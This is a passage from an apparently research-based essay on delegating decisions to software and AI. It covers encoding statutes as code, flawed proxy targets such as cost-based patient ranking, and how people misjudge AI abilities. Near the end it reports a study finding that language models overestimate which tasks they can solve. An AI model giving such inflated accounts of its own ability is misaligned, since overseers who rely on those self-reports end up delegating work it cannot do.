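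The gap between 498 tickets and one is partly due to the experiment's design, because the researchers told one group to follow the letter of the law and another to follow its intent. The students also had no legal training. But almost none of them wanted to drive under the program they had written. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the one exception would agree only if she could build in a backdoor for herself.

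### Fifteen versions of one statute

*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested whether adding someone with legal training to a programming team helps. Fifteen teams received the same extract from the US Bankruptcy Code. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-year law student. Each team had to build a web tool to ask people about their debts and tell them whether the extract applied.

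The extract lists debts that bankruptcy does not normally cancel, including debts from fraud, child support or alimony, and student loans. Courts agree that each debt needs a separate assessment, so someone who owes child support may still get relief from a student loan. This was supposed to be the easy part of the task, yet only two of the 15 tools handled it correctly, one from each kind of team. With so few teams, the study can't rule out a modest benefit from having a lawyer, but five of the six mixed teams got it wrong.

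The computer scientists tended to misread the law. Several teams thought people could escape a debt from fraud by taking out a student loan. One pair said this didn't seem right, but decided it was what the text meant. Other tools stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so they never mentioned student loans.

Most of the law students seem to have understood the extract, and the errors arose when they wrote instructions for their partners. These outlines and flow charts served as the specification, and many were inadequate. One flow chart ended as soon as the user reported a debt from fraud. In several other teams, the law student never explained how to handle someone with more than one kind of debt, so the programmer had to guess.

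The programmers then treated the written instructions as final, sometimes despite later spoken corrections. When one law student noticed that the tool skipped a question, the programmer replied that any mistake was in the outline, and the team changed nothing. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing, so the programmers checked whether the software worked without anyone who could judge its advice. Participants did not recognize the errors in their tools.

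In the mixed team that succeeded, by contrast, the law student asked how the program's files fitted together and read out court decisions about real debtors, and the programmer's questions led the team to revise the design. By the end, the law student was writing instructions in the code's own "if" and "else" form.

These were students who worked about three hours on average. Escher and colleagues compare these conditions to those of nonprofit projects and hackathons, and warn against applying the results to companies that have refined tax software over decades.

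Legal training doesn't make people write the same code from the same law either. In an Australian experiment in late 2020, three legally trained research assistants separately encoded the same four sections of the Copyright Act. On average, any two of them shared about 4% of their basic terms and none of their rules. In the second week, they met for two hours to agree on key terms before encoding three other sections. In that code, they shared 58% of their terms but only 1% of their rules.

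Those figures exaggerate the disagreement, because programmers can write one rule in several equivalent ways. After the researchers tidied the wording and structure, the coders had 17% of their rules in common in the first week and 39% in the second. Some of the remaining differences could affect a legal outcome. One coder treated "research or study" as a single condition, although an Australian court had considered the two separately.

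### Language models as translators

Language models can now do much of the translation of written rules into code, and interest in this has become widespread. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists government programmes for this in New Zealand, Denmark, France and Australia. In New South Wales, for example, one agency encoded a regulation on community gaming and another used the code to build a compliance tool.

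Encoding law by hand is slow, so researchers want models to do it. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) describes a way to turn statutes into Python code that keeps the links between provisions. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) had models translate tax cases and some of the relevant rules into a logic program. Without worked examples, smaller models solved only a handful of cases this way. OpenAI's o3 model did better without examples than in any other setting, which the paper takes as a sign that models could soon help encode whole bodies of law.

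Earlier models produced work of uneven quality. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) cites a study in which evaluators rated 60% of GPT-4's structured versions of legislation as equal to or better than manual ones. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a much smaller trial that tested a January 2024 version of ChatGPT on four legal statements. The model made up a programming interface, and the researcher didn't notice three of its failures until writing the paper.

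Those models are now well out of date, and current ones should make far fewer translation errors. A current model would probably also object if someone asked it whether a person's yearly pay, divided by 26, shows what that person earned in one particular fortnight. That could make false assumptions cheaper to find. But an agency that asks a model only to encode an averaging formula may get a faultless encoding of the formula. (A vague prompt creates a related problem, because the model has to fill in what the user left out.)

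### Would more detail close the gaps?

Shay and colleagues recommended a written specification and rigorous testing, both controlled by the legislature or the police. For a speed limit, this would probably help a lot. A specification might require one ticket each time a driver continuously exceeds the limit by more than 5 miles per hour for more than 30 seconds. Programs that competent programmers wrote to that specification would issue nearly the same number of tickets.

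However, the 30 seconds and the 5 miles per hour are policy choices that the text of a speed limit does not settle. Robohub reports that the experiment's results are a reason for caution about outsourcing such decisions, which need somebody with rule-making authority. If nobody with that authority specifies these details, a programmer has to make them up.

Robodebt needed a specification that relied on a safer assumption, not more detail about the calculation. The department could have specified how to round cents and handle leap years, and tested every line, and the system would still have assumed that people's pay was regular. If the department had required the system to obtain pay records for each fortnight before raising a debt, it would have had to assume only that those records were accurate. This would have taken more staff time and recovered less money, a serious drawback for officials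 whom Holmes described as trying to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings".

Adding detail can also change a law that legislators deliberately left open. The bankruptcy extract allows courts to cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". In most of the country, debtors have to prove that they can't maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have made good-faith efforts to repay. Two regional federal appeals courts follow a more lenient approach that lets judges consider any relevant circumstances.

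None of the nine teams without a law student recognized the phrase as ambiguous. Six repeated it and left users to decide what it meant, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one treated every student loan as impossible to cancel. All six mixed teams saw the ambiguity, but five resolved it by turning the courts' standards into strict rules that a program could apply. Their tools were more specific than the statute but also harsher, so a debtor who might have persuaded a judge could have given up after using one.

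The sixth mixed team left the question of hardship to an outside attorney. The Australian coders did something similar on a smaller scale by putting an asterisk beside terms that a person would need to interpret. A specification can be complete without defining every word, as long as it states when the software should stop and who should take over.

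## How does a measurable proxy replace the real goal?

A team that trains a model on a proxy has no written rule to check its work against, unlike programmers who encode a rule. The team may choose the proxy in several small steps, each of them sensible, and end up with one that is far from its original goal.

### From good leads to a credit score of 500

Passi and Barocas saw a measurable proxy replace the real goal at a company they call CarCorp. It collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or little credit history, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. In 2017 it processed nearly two million of them. Its managers worried that dealers would stop buying, so they asked the parent company's data scientists to help improve lead quality.

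Staff disagreed about what lead quality meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. But they agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, which meant that the dealer could arrange a loan. Lead quality therefore came to mean whether the person could get financing.

Dealers approve loans in different ways, so the teams decided to predict which dealer would finance which person. They needed records of dealers' past decisions, but few dealers shared them because they had little to gain. The data scientists concluded that they did not have enough data.

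CarCorp next considered credit scores, since dealers rely on them heavily. US law prevented it from getting exact scores without each person's consent, so it had only approximate ranges, for about a tenth of its leads. It planned to predict the ranges for everyone else, but its suppliers used different ones. For example, one used 476–525 and another 451–500. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts offered a shortcut based on market research and industry wisdom, which suggested that dealers were much more likely to finance someone with a score above 500. The task became predicting whether a person's score was above that threshold.

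Even that was too hard, because many people were in the 476–525 range, which includes scores on both sides of the line, and the models were only slightly better than chance at telling which side they were on. Free tax data by zip code did not help. The credit bureau Experian sold richer data, but the team could not tell whether it would help without buying it, and chose not to buy it. The company halted the project two months later.

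The project stopped because the model could not predict the proxy, which was whether a person's credit score was above 500. Nobody had yet had to show that this proxy matched what dealers wanted. Even a perfect model would not have told CarCorp which dealer would finance the people who scored above 500, and it would have held back people below 500 whom some dealers might have accepted. One analyst later attributed the failure to the thousands of reasons people have bad credit, many of which no data set could capture. That may well be why the last version failed, but the explanation no longer includes what dealers wanted.

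Passi and Barocas don't think the earlier version was clearly better. Matching people to dealers by past decisions would have repeated any prejudice in those decisions, while a cut-off at 500 might have led dealers to consider people they used to ignore. The staff never debated this and decided based on the available data and the cost of getting more.

### How quickly a chain of proxies weakens

CarCorp's chain had three links: from quality to financeability, from financeability to dealers' decisions, and from those decisions to credit scores. Suppose each link has a correlation of 0.8, which most analysts would call strong. If the errors in the three links are independent, the credit score correlates with lead quality at

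0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Squaring the correlation gives 0.26, so the score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in quality. These numbers are invented because nobody measured the real correlations at CarCorp.

The errors may not be independent, either. The correlation between the last proxy and the goal will be above 0.51 if the errors cancel out and below it if they build on each other. With three links of 0.8, it could in principle be anything from −0.35 to 1. A team therefore can't establish that its last proxy is sound by approving each step separately. It has to compare that proxy with the goal directly, perhaps by asking a few dealers to rate a few hundred leads.

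A link can also be strong in general but weak among the people the model would assess. Credit scores run from 300 to 850, and CarCorp's analyst thought a model could have distinguished a score of 750 from one of 450. But most of CarCorp's leads had scores between 300 and 600, where the differences are smaller and harder to explain.

### How data scientists choose a target

CarCorp was not unusual. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they chose what their models would predict. The data scientists mostly started with data collected for another purpose and worked out what it could stand for, whereas measurement theory assumes that researchers define a construct, design a test for it and then collect data.

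They judged a target variable by five criteria: validity (whether it reflects the construct), predictive performance, simplicity, the resources it required, and how easily it would transfer to other places. Several had hard cut-offs for predictive performance. One used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether to proceed, so the model had to rank a random positive case above a random negative one at least 70% of the time. They were more flexible about validity, probably because no single number measures it. This difference steadily pushes a project towards whatever target its data can predict.

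One researcher wanted to predict complications of diabetes and started with heart disease. That was hard to predict, so the researcher switched to kidney disease, which was more closely related to the blood markers in the data. Guerdan and colleagues call this strategy "swapping". The markers were so close to the definition of kidney disease that the model may not have discovered much. The researcher accepted this weakness because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter in a clinic.

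"Piggybacking" means borrowing a target or measure from an earlier project. A team that built an essay-scoring tool borrowed the field's most prominent accuracy measure and found that the most accurate model almost never gave the top mark. Some students were rewriting an essay 30 to 60 times to get that mark. "Composing" means combining several outcomes into one. To estimate the work ethic of new college students, one data scientist compared their high school grades with the grades their test scores would predict.

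Two of the strategies involved checking the proxy against the construct. In "refining", a data scientist adjusted the definition of an animal disease 20 or 30 times, checking with a vet which animals it misclassified. In "bridging", a team predicts a readily available measure and checks it against a better but scarcer one. An online learning company used pupils' performance on an early lesson to estimate their reading ability, then compared the estimates with test results from the few schools that supplied them.

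Guerdan and colleagues admire this improvisation and want tools that support it, rather than a return to planning everything in advance. They have a point, since the vet's definition probably improved with each round. But they interviewed 15 people from their own professional networks, so we can't tell from the interviews how often improvising leads to a bad target.

With current language models, a team has less need to use a bad proxy just because it is in the database. The models can read case notes and estimate a quality that nobody recorded, but someone still has to define that quality. In *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (2026), a team had an AI agent look for reasons why patients stayed in hospital too long. As the team gave it more detailed instructions about how different causes interact, the agent's reasoning became more systematic and mathematical,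 but the new definitions did not match the way clinical experts implicitly rated the causes. The experts' analysis was also incomplete. The AI found six kinds of problem that the experts had missed, including late discussions of patients' goals for their care.

### More data about the wrong quantity

The mathematics explains why a large data set doesn't repair a bad proxy. Let Y* be the construct, such as a patient's health need, and Y the proxy, such as the cost of the patient's care. X is everything the model knows about the patient. Standard training by minimizing squared error brings the model's predictions close to E[Y|X], the average value of the proxy among people with the same X. The organization needs E[Y*|X], the average value of the construct. The difference between them is

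gap(X) = E[Y*|X] − E[Y|X]

More records bring the model closer to E[Y|X], but they don't change the gap, which doesn't depend on the number of records.

Suppose two patients each need care worth $10,000 a year. The first gets all of it and costs $10,000. The second misses some of it because they can't take time off work for appointments, and costs $7,000. A programme for people with high needs enrols anyone whose predicted cost is at least $8,000, so it takes the first patient and rejects the second. A model trained on very little data might predict $9,000 for the second patient by luck. A model trained on millions of records will predict $7,000, and the programme will reject similar patients every time.

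Lowering the programme's threshold would solve the problem only if every patient's costs were below their needs by the same amount, such as $3,000. When the gap differs between patients, the ranking itself is wrong. A third patient who needs $8,000 of care and gets all of it will rank above the second patient at any threshold, despite being less ill.

The usual accuracy test doesn't show whether a proxy measures the intended construct. Developers hold back some records and check the model's predictions against them, but those records contain the same proxy. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates measuring the construct from predicting the measurement. A model can predict a poor measurement accurately, so developers need other evidence that the proxy measures the construct, such as expert review or a comparison with several related outcomes.

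Giving a model more information about each person can make its decisions worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) illustrates this with arrests, a common proxy for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch more offenders. That person may therefore be less likely to offend again, but is more likely to be arrested again. As a result, a model that takes neighbourhood into account will predict arrests more accurately but crime less accurately.

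Adding a feature to a model trained on a proxy can worsen its predictions of the construct the proxy stands for. This has been proved for a single extra feature Z in a model that is linear in Z. If, among people with the same values of the other features X, Z tends to rise with the proxy but fall with the construct, or the reverse, leaving Z out gives better predictions of the construct. When the proxy differs from the construct only by independent random noise, more information generally helps.

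### Predicting costs to find sick patients

The best-known real case is commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied this software. It used one year's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year.

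The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and compared them with the patients' diagnoses, laboratory tests and costs. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure than White patients with the same score.

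Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The bias arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, although everyone in the study had insurance. The paper suggests possible reasons for this gap, including transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

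To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of patients above that cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three of their own models on the hospital's data in the same way, but with different target variables. The table shows results for the patients each model ranked in its top 3%.

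| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three measures identified patients with high costs and many illnesses, so a developer could have defended any of them. But switching from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients among those identified.

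Obermeyer and colleagues call the original choice to predict costs reasonable, because the programme was partly meant to save money and most of the industry did the same. The Society of Actuaries also compared ten such algorithms by how well they predicted costs. But if the goal was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, the choice fails the flawless-system test, because a programme with a perfect forecast of costs would still pass over people who need care and don't get it. Even for saving money, avoidable costs would have been a closer target, since a programme can't save money on care that patients need anyway.

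The software's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to replace the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. By its measure, this reduced the bias by 84%.

PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified the algorithm as Impact Pro, sold by Optum. Optum said it appreciated the work but called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reported that two New York regulators wrote to Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, telling it to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it.

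Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later tested their own methods on a synthetic version of the data, which the 2019 team had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict costs. One used 150 pieces of information about each patient, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients.

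*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased of the three target variables using data from only 1,024 patients. The check therefore needs little data, but it works only if someone has recorded a better target to compare with the bad one.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

One of the 15 data scientists in the interviews was building a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease. The model predicted test results accurately. Then the data scientist realized that doctors had ordered the test only for people who already seemed ill, while the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone. The team found no way around this and gave up the project. An accuracy score could not have exposed the problem, because every patient in the data had taken the test.

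In the selective labels problem, past decisions determine whose outcomes appear in the records. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from several fields. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether defendants are arrested again before trial only if it releases them. Child welfare agencies learn whether a child has to be removed from home only if they investigate.

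The hypothetical benefits office would have the same difficulty. Suppose it receives 10,000 claims, investigates the 1,000 that look most suspicious and finds fraud in 200. It doesn't know which of the other 9,000 are fraudulent. If the supplier trains the model only on the investigated claims, the model learns to distinguish fraudulent claims from honest ones only among those that already looked suspicious. If the supplier counts the other 9,000 as honest, the model partly learns whom investigators choose to investigate. In either case, the training data will contain no confirmed examples of a type of fraud that investigators never look for.

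Statisticians can correct for the selection if the records contain everything that influenced both the earlier decisions and the outcomes, which is rare. The benefits office could get a better answer by investigating a few hundred randomly chosen claims. A bank could make some small loans to applicants it would normally reject, at a cost. A court can't reasonably release defendants at random, so it may have to accept more uncertainty or not use the model.

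### Predicting an outcome and preventing it

An organization can measure the right outcome perfectly and still not know whom to help. The patients at highest risk may not benefit most from extra care, although care management programmes assume they will. Suppose one patient has an 80% chance of going to hospital, which extra care would reduce to 78%. Another has a 40% chance, which the same care would reduce to 20%. A risk model ranks the first patient higher, but giving the care to 100 patients like the first would keep about 2 of them out of hospital, compared with 20 for patients like the second.

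If Y(0) is the outcome without help and Y(1) the outcome with it, a risk model estimates E[Y(0)|X] at best, but the programme needs E[Y(0) − Y(1)|X]. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same person, so estimating the difference requires an experiment or strong assumptions. Coston and colleagues also point out that if investigators helped some families in the past, those families' outcomes will look good, and a model that ignores this help may recommend leaving similar families alone.

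*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, criticizes systems that predict a person's future and base a decision about the person on the prediction, which it calls "predictive optimization". Its main objections include the gap between prediction and intervention, and it also objects to bad proxies and unrepresentative data. The paper examines eight such systems, including tools for pre-trial risk, and finds that its objections apply to all eight. It concludes that developers should have to justify using these systems, instead of critics having to prove harm. That seems right for decisions about jail, but it is a heavy demand for a list of patients to telephone, where a wrong prediction usually does much less harm.

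*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) tested ranking people by predicted benefit. The study followed 9,266 high-risk adults in Washington State on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. For four months, all their clinics ranked patients by predicted risk of emergency visits and hospital stays. One group of clinics then switched to ranking the same kind of high-risk patients by how much care management was predicted to reduce that risk. The staff who contacted patients did not know which method had produced their lists.

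The switch was associated with 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months (95% confidence interval 72 to 113), compared with the clinics that kept the old ranking. This is a large effect, but the clinics and Waymark, the company running the programme, chose which clinics would switch, so other differences between the clinics may explain part of it. Several of the researchers work for Waymark, which earns money when such visits fall. A randomized trial would be worth running because the change required no extra staff.

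### Rewarding the proxy and changing the goal

Managers saw proxies replace real goals in people's work long before they delegated tasks to AI. In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr described organizations that reward one behaviour but want another, such as universities that hope for good teaching but reward research. That year, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply "Goodhart's law" to any measure that stops working once it becomes a target.

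The hospital software went wrong because costs already misrepresented need before anyone used them to allocate care. Goodhart's law adds that a proxy that starts out accurate may become less so once people use it to make decisions. Some of CarCorp's credit scores came from the applicants themselves. If applicants had learned that the cutoff was 500, someone with a score of 490 would have had an obvious reason to report 500.

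Selecting the highest scorers on a proxy is disappointing even when everyone is honest. If a proxy and a goal are normally distributed and correlate at 0.51, people who are two standard deviations above average on the proxy will be only about one above average on the goal. (A system that optimizes the proxy directly can widen the difference further.)

Organizations can also change the goal to suit the proxy. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) studied clinical decision support tools whose target variables were not valid for the clinical goal. Developers justified continuing by pointing to other goals, and vague descriptions of what a tool did could hide its limitations. Hospitals that try to use such tools waste time and money, according to AlgoSoc's summary of the research, also titled *Burying the Lead* (2025).

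A hospital might want to predict which patients will need intensive care, but its records show only who was moved there, which also depends on how many beds were free. Developers might call a model trained on these records a predictor of "deterioration" and suggest using it to plan staffing. That may be a good use, although nobody would have chosen this target for it, and a doctor who sees the word "deterioration" may still treat the score as a medical warning.

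Reducing a goal is sometimes the right decision. *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (2025), which draws on work at a cancer registry in British Columbia, recommends trying a simpler version when the first goal proves too hard. A registry might automate only the pathology reports that software can process accurately and mark the rest for people to review. The software then does less of the same work, and everyone can see what it leaves out. In the intensive care example, however, the purpose has changed, so the hospital should decide again whether it wants the tool.

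### Is an imperfect proxy good enough?

A defender of these systems can reply that people use proxies too, and often worse ones. For example, an interviewer may judge applicants by how confident they seem. Decades of research have found that simple statistical formulas can beat experts at many prediction tasks, so rejecting every imperfect proxy would often mean keeping a worse method.

The 2019 hospital study supports this reply more than its reputation suggests. Doctors made some of the enrolment decisions, considering patients whose scores were above the 55th percentile. The patients who enrolled made up 1.3% of the sample and had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions. In a simulation that gave the same number of places to the patients with the highest predicted costs, those enrolled had 4.7%. So even the flawed proxy, applied mechanically, would have reached more illness than the existing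 process did, though the proportion of Black patients among those enrolled would have fallen slightly, from 19.2% to 17.2%. The simulation probably overstates the model's performance, because it ignores practical obstacles to enrolment, such as eligibility rules.

Choosing patients by predicted chronic conditions would have raised the selected group's share of all conditions to 7.6% and the proportion of Black patients in the group to 29.2%. Beating current practice was therefore a good reason to use a model, but not to keep predicting costs when the same records contained a better target. Obermeyer takes a similar view in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, saying that people alone can't manage millions of health care variables and that the aim was to show how to fix the problem.

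Comparing people with a model can be misleading when both are scored on the proxy. If doctors choose patients by need and the model chooses them by cost, scoring both on cost will make the doctors look worse whenever they correctly pick a sick patient who gets little care and so costs little. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan and colleagues) notes that researchers who compare human and AI decisions routinely score both on the proxy. People may also know things that the records omit, such as what a caller said on the phone.

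A fairer comparison would measure patients' needs as directly as possible in a small random sample. Nurses could examine 300 patients without seeing the model's scores or the doctors' choices, and the hospital could then check which method had picked out the patients with the greatest needs. This would cost far more per patient than looking up a bill, but the hospital would need to do it only for the sample.

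## Why do decision-makers misjudge what AI can do, in both directions?

Few organizations examine a blind random sample before deciding who should do a task. More often, a manager watches a demonstration or tries the system on a handful of cases, then guesses how it would handle the rest. People judge each other this way too, usually with good results. A job applicant who can explain a difficult tax rule can almost certainly add up a column of figures, because nearly everyone who has learned the first skill has also learned the second. AI's strengths don't follow the same pattern, so the same inference can lead a manager to hand over work that a system does badly or keep work that it would do well.

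### What one answer suggests about the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people revise their expectations of a language model after seeing one of its answers. Respondents estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict. Based on that model's predictions, people were more likely to revise after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

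The researchers then used these predicted beliefs to simulate people choosing questions for eight language models. They scored each model on how well its answers matched what people expected of it, with 1 as a perfect match. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) when users wanted only a better-than-even chance of a right answer, but lowest (0.379) when they required 99% confidence, because people expected it to succeed on questions that it got wrong. The gap at 99% was small, since the best score was 0.392. All eight models are now long out of date, and no real user delegated anything in the simulation.

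The argument doesn't depend on those models. In an example from the paper, one system can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Suppose an office has 100 questions, 40 in arithmetic and 30 in each kind of calculus. A user who understands the first system's limits gives it the 40 arithmetic questions and gets no wrong answers. A user who sees the second system solve a multivariable problem gives it all 100 and gets 30 wrong answers. The second system is at least as good on every question, but it is worse for anyone who must avoid mistakes.

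### Judging AI by what people find hard

In Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, the explanation is that people use human difficulty as a guide to AI difficulty. Their model has a simple core:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

A person judges the AI on its own terms when λ is 0 and exactly as they would judge a human when λ is 1. The model also assumes that people think in terms of a single overall ability, so they take failure on an easy question as strong evidence of low ability and success on a hard question as strong evidence of high ability.

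To test this, the researchers gave 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests to online participants and to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 in August 2023. ChatGPT got 82% right and the average person 67%. But ChatGPT got about a fifth of the questions wrong however hard people found them, including those that almost everyone could do. A current model would get nearly all of them right. Another 911 people predicted ChatGPT's results, and 222 predicted a random person's. Those predicting ChatGPT's results expected it to do worse on questions that people find hard, although the effect was about half as strong as in predictions about a person.

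In a second experiment, 117 people made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and saw after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. Humans succeeded on 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard questions. When the AI had a name and a chatty manner, 55% of participants ended up with this policy and 34% used the AI for every question. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% ended up with the best policy and 15% used the AI for every question.

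With ten questions of each kind, these success rates give about 14.4 right answers under the best policy, 13.2 if the AI answers everything, and 10.1 if people do. Refusing the AI altogether would therefore have lost over three times as many right answers as overusing it. That ratio depends on the questions the researchers selected, so it would be different in another office.

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot for parents. Participants saw it make one of two kinds of mistake. Asked which car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one, or it might give advice on baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake. The stranger mistakes put more people off the chatbot, even though most of its answers were very useful. Afterwards, 39% of those who saw the stranger mistakes chose a link to the chatbot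 over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones.

### What later experiments add

Later studies give this account mixed support. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict the choices GPT-4o would make on a person's behalf. The predictions were much closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's, as projection would imply.

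The most direct test, however, did not find that mistakes on easy tasks reduce people's reliance on AI more than mistakes on hard tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. Those who had seen easy failures bid $0.23 on average and those who had seen hard failures bid $0.25, a difference that was not significant. Easy failures did reduce people's general expectations of AI slightly more. Perhaps people stop using human difficulty to predict AI performance when they can see the pattern of errors. These participants saw ten results in order of difficulty and then a summary,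 whereas those who made predictions about ChatGPT saw only one result.

People also carry their impressions of AI from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants who rated the assistant's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, they changed their ratings about half as much as they should have under probability theory. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational, which seems too strict, because performance on one task is some evidence of a system's general quality. Whether 3 points is too much depends on how closely the system's abilities are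 related. But participants' delegation decisions followed these beliefs, so an office that has had good results with AI-written emails may be too quick to trust AI with eligibility decisions.

Experience doesn't reliably stop people from overestimating how much time AI will save them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 2,691 participants, that used small tasks such as adding 27 and 56. People expected a chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved 7.5. On the easier versions it made them 10 seconds slower, because writing a prompt took longer than doing the task. Participants who had just done two tasks with the chatbot then chose it for 44.5% of easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone, and they were less likely to think they would be faster without it. AI built into a form or a spreadsheet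 would avoid much of this delay, but the result shows that a task can be well within AI's ability and still not be worth delegating.

### Misjudging one's own ability

To delegate well, people also have to know which cases they would get wrong themselves. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), using 100 pictures that each had to be matched to one of ten categories. The AI was an image classifier that is now obsolete. Participants in one group, who knew the AI's overall accuracy, could classify each picture themselves or pass it to the AI. In another condition, the AI passed a picture to a person whenever its confidence fell below average human accuracy.

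| Who answered | Pictures classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |

The people who could delegate did slightly better than those working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. They would have done better by delegating every picture to the AI. The AI improved by ten points when it could hand the pictures it was unsure about to people, even though people were less accurate overall. People and AI had different weaknesses, but only the AI delegated in a way that took good advantage of the difference.

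Reluctance to use AI doesn't seem to explain this. In a second experiment, the researchers told people to delegate whenever they felt unsure. Most did, but accuracy hardly improved. Enforcing the rule automatically raised accuracy by 2.7 points over the baseline. For the harder pictures, people's decisions to delegate were unrelated to difficulty. People were right on 87% of the pictures they felt surest about and 43% of those they felt least sure about, so their sense of certainty was informative, but not accurate enough to beat a simple rule applied to the AI's own scores.

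Whether people misjudge their own performance may depend on the task. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), which used a logic task, people who did better delegated less and estimated their own errors realistically. Yu and colleagues' participants also predicted quite accurately how long they would take without AI.

Letting an AI choose its own tasks works only if it can predict which ones it will do well. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that the language models it tested were overconfident about which tasks they could solve. They remained overconfident after repeated failures, although some, particularly Claude models, became much less so. Newer models may predict their own success more accurately. An office can check this by comparing a model's predictions with its results on the office's own cases, which is a better guide than asking the model whether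 it can do the job.

### Average scores and the wrong unit

A manager who distrusts impressions may turn to test scores, and these can mislead too. The economist Joshua Gans offers an analogy in Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. A bridge has a short span of 2 metres and a long one of 8 metres, and longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the distance on the short span and 80% on the long one, so the average span underfoot is

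0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

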